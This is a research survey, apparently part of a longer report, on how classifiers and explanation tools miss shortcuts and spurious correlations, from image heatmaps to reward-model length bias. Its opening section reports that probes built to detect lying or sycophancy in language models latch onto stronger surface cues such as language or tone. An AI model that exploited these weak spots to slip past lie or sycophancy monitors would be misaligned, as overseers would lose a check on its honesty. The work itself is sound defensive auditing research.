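Until recently, an auditor had little basis for guessing which of several available cues a model would use. In August 2026, researchers published experiments that predict which of two text features a model will use. They chose 37 features that a passage can have or lack, including being in Spanish rather than English, being in capital letters, containing code, lying, and being sycophantic (agreeing with a user's false claim).

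The researchers were able to build training sets for 663 of the 666 possible pairs of features. In each set, the two features coincided perfectly. For example, one class was Spanish code and the other was English prose. A classifier could separate them by language or by the presence of code, and nothing in the training data showed which was intended. The researchers then tested the classifier on the missing combinations, Spanish prose and English code. They also reversed each pair, training another classifier to separate English code from Spanish prose, which made 1,326 contests in total.

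The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and trained two kinds of classifier. Fine-tuning adjusted all of the model's weights until it gave the right class label. A probe leaves the model unchanged and learns a weighted sum of its activations, here averaged over the passage. The researchers measured each classifier's preference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, so a preference of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1. They then gave every feature a single number, its strength, chosen so that

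preference for A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

The researchers calculated each feature's strength from results on pairs of features, much as chess ratings are calculated from games between players. To check these strengths, they left out one pair at a time, recalculated the strengths from the other pairs, and predicted which feature the classifier would follow in the missing pair. They were correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes.

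For probes, there is a geometric explanation. Suppose that having feature A adds a vector u to a passage's average activations and lacking it subtracts u, and that feature B does the same with v. Measured from the overall average, the two training classes lie at u + v and −u − v, so a simple probe reads along the direction u + v. A passage with A but not B lies at u − v, and its score is

(u − v) · (u + v) = |u|² − |v|²

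The probe therefore relies on whichever feature moves the activations further, regardless of what the developer wanted to detect. This holds only approximately for real activations and less well for fine-tuned classifiers, which responded more strongly to small planted marks, such as a fixed phrase, than expected from the activations. The two rankings of the 37 features had a rank correlation of 0.63.

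Features that run through the whole text, such as the language or the replacement of letters with digits, were among the strongest, while lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one test, the training data paired lies with an emotional tone and true statements with a flat one. The classifier then classified a flat passage as true, at odds of about 270 to 1, even though it included the claim that underground clockwork engines cause the tides.

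A classifier meant to catch lying or sycophancy in language models can learn a shortcut that its test score doesn't reveal. Developers may have few natural examples of such behaviour and so produce them with special prompts. If all the sycophantic replies answer users asking for reassurance, the classifier may learn to recognise those users. It would still score excellently on held-out examples from the same source, but would miss sycophancy towards everyone else. An auditor could start by checking whether strong features like language, format or tone differ between the two classes. A perfect overlap between a feature and a class is an extreme case, though, and developers have less to worry about if their data contain many counterexamples.

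The researchers also tested several remedies:

- **Naming the intended feature in the prompt** usually moved fine-tuned classifiers towards it but barely affected probes.
- **Making the weaker feature more extreme**, for instance by making every sentence a blatant lie, changed the outcome in only one of 663 probe contests. With fine-tuning, it reversed 58% of the closest contests but not the clear ones.
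- **Adding one of the two missing combinations to the training data**, with the intended labels, led to correct answers on the other in 69% of cases. It failed consistently when the difference in strength was above about 12.7, and most of these failures involved behaviours like lying.
- **Adding individual counterexamples** helped according to how many there were, not what share of the data they made up.

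A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, gave more weight to all of the safety-related features when fine-tuned, with a large improvement for harmful advice and smaller ones for the rest. Across four other models of different sizes and makes, probe rankings were nearly identical (rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99) and fine-tuning rankings were similar (0.82 to 0.92). Reward models, which score replies to train language models, followed the same ranking in an earlier test with 21 features.

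A single strength per feature doesn't explain every result. When the researchers paired confidence with a happy mood, the fine-tuned classifier followed the mood, but when they paired confidence with a sad mood, it followed the confidence. When features had similar strength, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave the same answer to almost every input, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the classifier followed. Probes and fine-tuning also agreed less when the researchers combined six features instead of two, which is a serious limitation because real datasets contain many cues at once.

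People designed the experiments, but AI systems wrote the code and ran them, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers' biggest concern is that language models also wrote most of the passages and checked their labels, while the researchers only spot-checked the results. They think the overall account has about an 80% chance of being correct, and that at least one of their conclusions is more likely than not to be wrong.

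## What explanation tools show someone who does not know the shortcut

An auditor who can't rely on test scores can use tools that explain a model's individual answers. Researchers have exposed many shortcuts with these tools, but often in demonstrations where they already knew what to look for. The tools are much less useful to someone who doesn't know what the shortcut is.

### How the tools work

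The simplest form of feature attribution, the method behind heatmaps, uses the gradient, which measures how strongly the model's score for a class reacts to a slight change in a pixel. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the picture with random noise added. Guided Backpropagation traces the score back through the network and discards negative values on the way. Integrated Gradients fades the picture in from a blank image, usually black, and averages the gradients over the whole fade. For a pixel with value x and starting value b, the attribution is

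(x − b) × average gradient

Two reasonable explanation tools can rank the same pixels differently, even for a very simple model. Suppose a model's score for "horse" is twice the brightness of a tag pixel plus three times the brightness of a horse pixel. The gradient is 2 for the tag pixel and 3 for the horse pixel, so the horse pixel ranks first. If the tag pixel is bright (0.9) and the horse pixel is dark (0.2), Integrated Gradients gives 1.8 for the tag pixel and 0.6 for the horse pixel, so the tag pixel ranks first.

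Concept activation measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user chooses. The best-known version, TCAV, works like this:

1. The user collects pictures that contain the concept, such as a hospital tag, and others that don't.
2. A simple classifier learns to separate the two groups by their activations in one layer. Its weights give a direction for the concept.
3. TCAV calculates how much the score for a class would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction, and combines the results for many inputs.

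In the toy layer with the tag direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), a model that adds the first and third activations has a sensitivity of 0.6 to the tag, while a model that uses only the third has a sensitivity of 0. TCAV would distinguish them, but only if the user thought to collect pictures of tags.

The last kind of tool ranks the training examples by their influence on an answer. An influence function estimates how much the loss on a test input t would change if a training example i counted slightly more in training:

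influence of i on t = −∇ℓ(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(i)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, and H describes how the training loss curves around the current weights. If two examples change the weights in similar directions, counting one more heavily in training lowers the loss on the other. So if a network relies on a hospital tag, the most influential training examples for a tagged X-ray should also have tags.

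### An experiment with planted shortcuts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested all three kinds of tool on shortcuts they had planted. One task was to sort X-rays of children's hands into five age groups. The team added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a slight background blur to the training X-rays of one group, children just before puberty. They also ran the experiment on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

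To confirm that a network relied on a cue, they calculated a spurious score. They took inputs without the cue that the network had not assigned to the target group, added the cue, and measured what percentage switched to that group. They called a network faulty if more than 85% switched, and clean only if fewer than 10% switched for all three cues and every class.

They then compared heatmaps with a standard measure of visual similarity, on which identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. The team read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They made three comparisons:

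- Known-signal detection compares the faulty network's heatmap for an input with the cue to an ideal heatmap that marks only the cue. A high value is good.
- Cause for concern compares the faulty and clean networks' heatmaps for inputs without the cue. A high value is bad, because an auditor who has only such inputs sees nothing unusual.
- False alarm compares the two networks' heatmaps for inputs with the cue. A high value is bad, because the clean network then looks as if it uses the cue.

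The table gives the results for the hand X-rays.

| Method | Tag: known signal | Tag: concern | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known signal | Blur: concern | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

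All four methods marked the tag fairly well when it was in the picture, but none marked the blur. They also tended to mark the tag for clean networks. Similarity to the ideal heatmap for a faulty network was 0.46 to 0.61 for clean networks and 0.65 to 0.81 for faulty ones. In the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched that ideal heatmap better for clean networks (0.76) than for faulty ones (0.71).

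The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps give no warning when the tag is absent from the picture. But three of the four methods scored below 0.4, which is weak similarity on their own scale, so the faulty and clean networks' heatmaps did differ. Heatmaps from two clean networks trained from different starting weights would probably differ somewhat too, and the measure has no baseline for that difference. In any case, an auditor usually has no clean copy of the network for comparison.

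When the team supplied the tag, the stripes and the blur as concepts, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. When the team supplied only parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, such as the wrist and finger joints, the results for faulty networks were statistically indistinguishable from those for clean ones. An auditor who tried only medically sensible concepts would therefore have no reason to suspect a tag. However, TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps.

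The influence rankings worked if the team started from an X-ray with the cue, because more of the top-ranked training examples then had the cue too. But a common check on these rankings counts how many of the top examples belong to the same class as the test input, and faulty networks did better on this check than clean ones, so an auditor who used it would have become more confident in the faulty network.

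Influence rankings can also help an auditor who starts from an input without the cue, but only if the shortcut caused the model to get that input wrong. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network trained to recognise sheep from pictures with an artificial patch. For a misclassified test picture that had no patch, the most influential training pictures showed sheep with patches. A heatmap of the test picture could not reveal the patch, because it wasn't there.

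### What people conclude from explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people to judge a dog-breed classifier. Of these, 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with machine learning. The team told only one of two groups that the classifier might use spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

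| Participants saw | Clean model, not told | Clean model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The paper concludes that none of the tools worked for people who didn't know about the shortcut, because their median rating for the faulty model was 3, the middle of the scale, rather than a rejection. But people who saw only predictions gave that model a 4, and all three tools lowered the ratings by a statistically significant amount. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, uninformed people also rated the clean model higher than the faulty one. With influence rankings, they gave both models a 3, so the rankings made them warier without helping them tell the models apart. Even where the tools had an effect, a rating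 of 3 doesn't identify the shortcut or show what to fix.

One-point differences also call for caution. Informed people who saw only predictions gave the clean model a median of 3 and the faulty one a 4, though the clean model should have scored higher. The only median below 3 came from informed people who used TCAV, probably because TCAV scores each named concept separately, which made it easier to connect the warning with the tag.

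Whether people would recommend a model is also an imperfect measure of whether they have found its shortcut. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) report pilot studies in which people called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. For their main study, they instead asked 240 participants which attributes a model used to tell apart two imaginary animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training pictures, the animals' colour and block shape were also correlated with the species. Changing only the legs reversed 42% of the model's answers, compared with 7% for colour and 4% for block shape.

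Each participant saw one of three displays. The simplest was a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the model's score, with no explanation. Another showed pictures that a program had altered step by step to change the score. The last showed groups of pictures for concepts that a program had found inside the model. People did better with the grid than with the concepts. They did about equally well with the grid and the altered pictures, though the altered pictures helped with some individual attributes. The grid was not a strong baseline, because participants in an earlier 50-person test had struggled to find both biases with it. The participants also had an easier task than an auditor, since they only had to judge whether each attribute on a list was relevant.

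Heatmaps helped people who did not know the shortcut in an experiment from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021). A network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Over three rounds, participants studied 15 pictures with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for new pictures without heatmaps. By the last round, people who had studied heatmaps made with Grad-CAM predicted 84% of the answers correctly, compared with 63% for people who had seen no heatmaps. People who had studied heatmaps that marked eye-catching areas without using the network scored 61%, so the benefit did not come from simply having more to look at.

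This is good evidence that heatmaps can teach people a rule they weren't told about. However, the researchers chose the pictures so that the network got half of them wrong, and an auditor whose test data share the shortcut would see far fewer errors. In another task, the same tools did not help people predict when a network would confuse kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because a heatmap marks a place, such as an ear, but doesn't show which property of the ear matters.

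### What a program can detect in explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the pessimistic conclusion of the planted-shortcut experiment. They argue that the experiment's measures are hard to interpret and can't be compared across tools. They tested the measures on heatmaps of pure noise and on ideal heatmaps that marked exactly what each network used. The noise scored 0.965 to 0.996 on the three measures and the ideal heatmaps scored 0.990 to 1, so the measures barely distinguished them.

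Their alternative replaces the human reader with a program:

1. For each planted cue, train 100 networks that rely on it and 100 that don't.
2. Generate explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and train a classifier to tell which kind an explanation came from.
3. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. Its accuracy is the score, and guessing gives 0.5.

On this measure, the noise scored 0.51 and the ideal heatmaps 0.82. The team then tested real tools on networks that identified shapes in two sets of artificial pictures, dSprites and 3dshapes. The cues were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise over the whole picture.

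| Pictures and cue | Heatmaps | Influential examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Every tool scored above chance. On 3dshapes, heatmaps scored at least 0.98 even for pictures that lacked the cue and came from a class not associated with it. Cardozo and colleagues found no obvious sign in these heatmaps that a person could have used.

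The experiment shows that explanations can contain information about a shortcut, but no people took part, so the scores don't measure what an auditor would notice. The classifier also had a large advantage over an auditor who has a single network and no labelled examples. It was not given the cue's location, but it learned from many explanations labelled by whether the network was faulty, and the faulty networks in the test relied on the same cue as those in training. The scores don't show whether a classifier trained on squares would recognise a network that relies on something else, so this kind of classifier might be useful for screening networks for a known fault but not necessarily for discovering a new one.

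### Watermarks that stand out in every heatmap

Heatmaps may often depend more on the image than on the network. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell dogs from cats on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so networks could use it as a shortcut. In the balanced version, half of each had one, and in the third, none did. The team trained 25 networks on each version and tested them on all three. The table gives the average AUCs.

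| Training photographs | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermark balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

In the first row, the networks' AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once the watermark no longer favoured dogs, which shows that they had learned the shortcut. Networks trained on balanced photographs did equally well on all three tests.

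The team then applied five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and the method that first revealed the copyright tag in the horse photographs. They divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average for the whole picture. This ratio was about 1 for photographs without a watermark. Adding the watermark raised it to about 2 for every method and all three kinds of network.

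Whether a photograph had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut or balanced in training explained only 2% to 3%. The ratio was consistently slightly higher for networks that had learned the shortcut, but the difference was far too small to show whether any single network had learned it. Networks that had never seen a watermark in training gave it the most importance.

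The likely cause is that watermarks are bright and have sharp edges. A simple edge filter, which doesn't use the network, produced pictures similar to the heatmaps. The team also reversed the encoding of the photographs, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. This leaves the picture unchanged, and the networks performed much as before. But Integrated Gradients and two other methods generally gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was there than when it wasn't. Integrated Gradients may do this because it multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from the starting value.

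In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal photographs and brightened half of the vehicle photographs, then trained networks to tell animals from vehicles. The networks' AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness was no longer correlated with the class. Four of the five methods attributed more importance to lightness in brighter photographs, whether or not the network had learned to use it. The fifth, Deconvolution, responded to darkening and brightening only in networks that had learned the shortcut, as an auditor would want, but it had no such advantage with watermarks.

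Some of the importance that heatmaps give to watermarks may be justified. A watermark brightens the fur underneath, so a network trained on balanced photographs may use the watermark's pixels to correct for this, without treating the watermark as a sign of a dog. Even the networks that had never seen a watermark did slightly worse on photographs that had one, so it affected their answers too. In both cases, a heatmap can correctly show that the watermark matters and still lead an auditor to wrongly report a shortcut. The experiment used only one type of network, and the heatmaps ignored whether a pixel counted for or against a class. For the horse photographs, the heatmaps alone would have been weak evidence, but erasing the tag or pasting it in also changed the classifier's answers.

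Other methods may do better. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting dark area to chest X-rays of enlarged hearts. They measured how much of the cue fell within the top 10% of pixels in each heatmap. A version of SHAP that scores whole patches of the picture located the tag very well but did poorly on the lines. Attri-Net, a network designed to base its diagnosis on its own heatmaps, gave the most balanced results. Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network used the cue. They knew where each cue was and included only X-rays whose diagnosis changed with it, so the study measured how well the tools confirm a known shortcut and did not test whether people could find an unknown one.

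### Missed shortcuts and false alarms together

A tool is useful to an auditor only if its results differ between faulty and clean models. Suppose that 10 out of 100 models rely on a watermark, and that a heatmap highlights it for 9 of those 10 and for 72 of the other 90. When an auditor sees the watermark highlighted, the chance that the model relies on it is 9 in 81, or 11%, barely above the 10% before looking. If the heatmap highlighted the watermark for only 9 of the 90 clean models, the chance would be 50%.

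If the auditor looks only at pictures without a watermark, no heatmap can highlight one, so the auditor will miss the faulty models no matter how many of these pictures they check. The auditor also can't estimate the false alarm rate without clean models for comparison, and building those requires knowing which cue to remove.

Even when a heatmap highlights the right object, the model may still be using a shortcut. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained networks to recognise items of clothing pasted onto photographs, with a coloured patch, the background or a colour tint as the shortcut. Some training methods penalised heatmaps that marked anything outside the clothing. On average, these methods raised the share of heatmap importance on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points, but they raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the shortcut no longer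 went with the label. Training on pictures with the background removed raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Penalising bad heatmaps may therefore make a model look much better to an auditor without stopping it from using its shortcut.

### Testing a named suspicion

The tools are more useful once an auditor suspects a particular cue, which helps explain why earlier research was more encouraging. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, heatmaps revealed planted shortcuts, but the researchers assumed that the auditor already knew about the cue. Their later paper describes how to test for a visible cue such as a tag. With heatmaps, the auditor should choose pictures that contain the tag and explain the score for the class associated with it. With TCAV, the auditor has to include the tag as one of the concepts. With influence rankings, the auditor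 should check whether the top-ranked training examples for a tagged picture also have tags.

Combining many explanations can help an auditor find a possible shortcut to investigate. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that single heatmaps may fail to reveal a shortcut even when a model uses it consistently. Its method divides images into labelled regions and tabulates how much each type of region contributed to the model's predictions across the dataset. This detected shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of images. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) groups the sounds that recur in a classifier's explanations so that a person can review them. The shortcuts it uncovered include a classifier's use of laughter to detect applause.

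Such summaries can only include things that a program can separate from their surroundings. When Adebayo and colleagues segmented their X-rays automatically, the hospital tag came out as a separate segment in only 25% of the examples, and the method did not work for the stripes or the blur.

Heatmaps can highlight a cue that a model doesn't use as a shortcut, so an auditor who suspects a cue should also change it and measure the effect on the model's output. Changing a tag is easy, but changing a medical finding is harder. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that adds a chosen finding to a chest X-ray and leaves most of the rest unchanged. Radiologists found the edited X-rays realistic. Tests with these X-rays suggest that leading models trained to diagnose several conditions at once may use one condition as a shortcut for another.

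## Why the data alone do not say which correlation is spurious

Changing a cue and measuring a model's output can show that the model relies on the cue, but not whether it should. Lin, Tan and colleagues proved in *ZIN* (2022) that inputs and labels alone are not enough to identify which cues are spurious.

### Two explanations for one table

Their example has a yes/no label and two yes/no features, such as the shape and colour of a handwritten digit. Shape matches the label in 75% of cases and colour in 85%.

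| Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.6375 |
| Yes | No | 0.1125 |
| No | Yes | 0.2125 |
| No | No | 0.0375 |

Two opposite processes produce this table. In the first, shape is the intended feature. It determines the label, with the same 25% error rate everywhere, and the colour is a by-product of the label. Half the examples come from an environment where colour matches the label 80% of the time, and half from one where it matches 90% of the time, which averages 85%. The four shares are then:

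- both match: 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375
- only shape matches: 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125
- only colour matches: 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125
- neither matches: 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375

In the second process, colour determines the label and matches it 85% of the time in both environments. Shape is the by-product, and matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, an average of 75%. Each entry in the table is the same product as before with the factors in the opposite order, so the table is identical.

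A model that uses colour is sound if the second process is the real one and unsafe if the first is. However many examples an auditor reads, they will end up with the same table. The two processes look different only to someone who knows which environment each example came from:

| | First process, environments 1 and 2 | Second process, environments 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shape matches the label | 75%, 75% | 80%, 70% |
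| Colour matches the label | 80%, 90% | 85%, 85% |

The intended feature is the one with a constant link to the label. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, write this requirement as

E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₁] = E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₂]

Here Φ(x) is the model's representation of an input, h is any value it can take, and e₁ and e₂ are two environments. Inputs with the same representation should have the same average label in both environments.

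### The general result

The theorem extends the example to any pooled data that contain a spurious feature. Another process can produce the same distribution of inputs and labels, but with at least some of the spurious features as intended ones. Lin and colleagues count the direct causes of the label as intended features, because their link with the label holds when other things change.

The proof uses the fact that a joint probability can be factored in more than one order:

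P(shape) × P(label | shape) × P(colour | label, shape) = P(colour) × P(label | colour) × P(shape | label, colour)

The right-hand side is a recipe for the alternative process:

1. Draw a colour with the frequency seen in the data.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 and use it to choose the label. In the example, the label matches the colour if the number is below 0.85.
3. Draw a second random number and use it to choose the shape, with the probabilities seen in the data for that label and colour.

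The alternative process in the theorem need not be plausible. For the horse photographs, the process would start with a copyright tag, and the tag would determine whether a horse appears. Anyone who knows how photographs are made would reject this, but that knowledge comes from outside the dataset. An auditor may have no such knowledge about a faint pattern in an X-ray that nobody can name.

### Programs that guess the environments

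Several programs try to work out the environments from the pooled data. The one by Creager and colleagues, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model.
2. Sort the training examples into two groups, so that the model's representation predicts the label as differently as possible in each.
3. Treat the groups as environments and train a new model whose representation has the same link with the label in both.

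If the ordinary model uses only the spurious cue, the second step separates the examples where the cue matches the label from those where it doesn't, and the new model learns to ignore the cue. On the waterbird photographs, this raised accuracy on the worst group by 18% compared with standard training.

Lin and colleagues tested EIIL on two sets of coloured digits, one for each process in the example. In the test images, the unintended feature matched the label only 10% of the time. They also compared learning from failure, which concentrates training on the examples that a simpler model gets wrong, and invariant risk minimization (IRM), which is meant to learn a representation on which the same classifier works best in every environment. For IRM, the team supplied the environment that each example came from.

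| Method | Told the environments | Test accuracy, shape intended | Test accuracy, colour intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Learning from failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Trained on the intended feature only | – | 72.1% | 85.0% |

The ordinary model relies on colour in both sets because colour predicts the label better than shape does. EIIL therefore discards colour in both, which works when shape is the intended feature but fails badly when colour is. Its training accuracy was similar in the two cases, at 72.5% and 74.0%, so a developer could not have detected the failure from it. Only IRM did well on both sets.

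Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result for graphs (networks of linked parts, such as molecules) in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* They propose getting round it by assuming instead that the same part, whether intended or spurious, has the stronger link with the label in every environment. They argue that this also resolves the example from Lin and colleagues. But colour has the stronger link in all four environments above, under both processes, so somebody still has to know whether the stronger cue is the intended one.

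### Information that breaks the tie

Known environments help only if the spurious correlation differs between them. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference with a number, γ. In the paper's linear model, no amount of data identifies the intended features if the spurious correlation is the same everywhere. If it differs, then under some further conditions the number of examples needed grows as 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples that number. In simulations, a program correctly selected 20% of the intended features when γ was 0.1 and 100% when γ was 0.6. A few hospitals where the spurious correlation differs widely can therefore be more useful than many where it is similar.

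Even with varied environments, finding the intended features may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues constructed cases in which trying every possibility would succeed with a moderate number of examples, but no fast method would. Their result relies on the unproven assumption that a related search problem has no fast solution.

When nobody recorded the environments, an auxiliary variable such as the date or location of each example can sometimes replace them. ZIN, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, has two competing parts. One groups the examples by the auxiliary variable to make the model's cues look as unstable as possible, while the other looks for cues that stay stable anyway. It requires two conditions, where H is the uncertainty that remains about the label Y:

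- For every grouping, H(Y | intended features, group) = H(Y | intended features). Once the intended features are known, the group adds nothing.
- For each spurious feature, at least one grouping satisfies H(Y | spurious feature) − H(Y | spurious feature, group) ≥ C, where C is above zero. The feature's link with the label has to change between groups.

Under some technical assumptions, ZIN selects exactly the intended features if and only if both conditions hold. A variable computed from the labels, with or without the inputs, breaks the first condition. A program therefore can't create the missing information from the data it already has, and the groups that EIIL creates are based on this mistake. Chen and colleagues object that the conditions can't be verified without more assumptions.

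In practice, the choice of auxiliary variable matters a lot. Lin and colleagues trained models to detect smiles in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the spurious cue. Worst-case test accuracy was 47.6% with standard training, 67.3% for ZIN with seven auxiliary variables, and 75.0% for IRM, which was given each person's gender. One of the seven variables was high cheekbones. A smile may make cheekbones look higher, in which case this variable depends on the label and breaks the team's rule. In another test, models trained to identify land cover from satellite data were tested on Africa, which was not in the training data. ZIN scored 66.1% with location as the auxiliary variable but 62.5% with climate, which itself helps to predict land cover. EIIL, with no auxiliary variable, scored 64.8%.

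An intervention can also show which correlation is spurious. The auditor changes the cue and checks whether the correct label changes, whereas in a test of reliance the auditor checks whether the model's answer changes. For example, a car with a copyright tag pasted onto it is still a car, so the correlation between the tag and the label "horse" is spurious. However, somebody has to know the correct label after the change, and Bell and Wang point out that most training data are a fixed snapshot in which researchers can't intervene.

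The last option is to state what the task is supposed to measure. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), an AI agent rated the features of a chest X-ray model from 0 to 10 on whether each was a spurious cue rather than evidence of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). It scored 38 features at 8 or more, including chest drains, heart monitor leads and text printed on the image. The agent could do this because it had the name of the disease and some general medical knowledge, neither of which is in the correlations.

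### Chest drains and the purpose of a diagnosis

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes how a radiologist read the errors of a network trained on NIH-CXR14 and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain, although 80% of all collapsed lungs in the test set had one. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. The cases without drains were also more dangerous, because untreated collapsed lungs can be fatal, while treated ones are usually harmless.

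The drain could be legitimate evidence for a different purpose. Suppose a hospital wants to search its archive for everyone who has ever had a collapsed lung. A drain is a good sign that a doctor diagnosed one, and a network that didn't use it would miss patients whose lungs had already re-expanded. A radiologist might still object, because doctors also use drains to remove fluid from around the lungs. Specialists could reasonably disagree about whether to use the drain, and they couldn't determine from more X-rays in the same archive whether the list should include people who have recovered.

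A statistician could even defend using the drain in an ordinary diagnostic model. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) notes that a well-calibrated model, one whose stated probabilities match the actual frequencies, must take drains into account. Suppose 75% of patients with a drain have a collapsed lung, compared with 25% of those without, and a patient's lungs look equally consistent with either diagnosis. The accurate probability of a collapsed lung is then 75% if there is a drain and 25% if there isn't. These probabilities are correct for the population the model was trained on but wrong for new patients who haven't been treated yet.

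Kina and Petersen trained a network on data with a strong association between chest drains and collapsed lungs. Its AUC was 0.995 on test X-rays where the two went together and 0.23, far worse than guessing, where they did not. They then adjusted its outputs as if the disease were equally common with and without a drain, which brought both AUCs to 0.73. To make this correction, they had to know which patients had drains and to have decided that drains shouldn't count as evidence of the disease.

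Some correlations are stable across environments but still unacceptable. Bell and Wang give the example of programs that detect abusive posts. Minority groups are frequent targets of online abuse, so words like "gay" and "lesbian" predict it. A program that uses this correlation will also flag harmless posts by or about those groups. Whether a developer keeps the correlation therefore depends on whether they judge it by how well it carries over to new data or by the harm it does.

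### Reply length in preference data

Preference data record which of two replies a person preferred, and developers use them to train reward models. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 replies with such a model and found that longer ones tended to score higher. It calls this contrary to what people intend, since length alone should not decide how helpful a reply is. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that the people who compare replies may unconsciously associate length with quality.

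But longer replies can also be better because they contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) treats a reply's desirability and the amount of information in it as separate parts of its quality. People who choose a longer reply may have wanted the extra detail, or they may have skimmed both replies and taken length as a sign of effort, but the recorded choice is the same either way. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that many different reward functions fit the same preferences, however many comparisons there are, so a spurious feature can look just like a relevant one.

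A developer who wrongly treats length as purely spurious can make a model worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty on long replies. The replies became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that some recent reward models now overcorrect and penalise long replies. Its standard is that length should make no difference between equally correct answers, not that reward models should ignore length altogether. To test this, it uses school mathematics questions, each with a short correct answer, a long correct answer and a wrong one. Because these questions have known solutions, a reward model that scores the wrong answer above the long correct one is clearly at fault. For medical advice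 or an essay, people would first have to agree on how much detail a good reply needs.

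## Automated search through data and model outputs

Programs can group a model's errors, propose cues, count how often each cue appears with a label, and edit inputs to test whether the model relies on it. Someone who knows the task still has to decide whether a correlation is spurious.

### Grouping a model's errors

Slice discovery automates the work of reading through a model's errors. A program takes a trained model and labelled inputs, and returns slices, which are groups of similar inputs that the model often gets wrong. If the model relies on a shortcut, some slices should consist of inputs for which the shortcut gives the wrong label.

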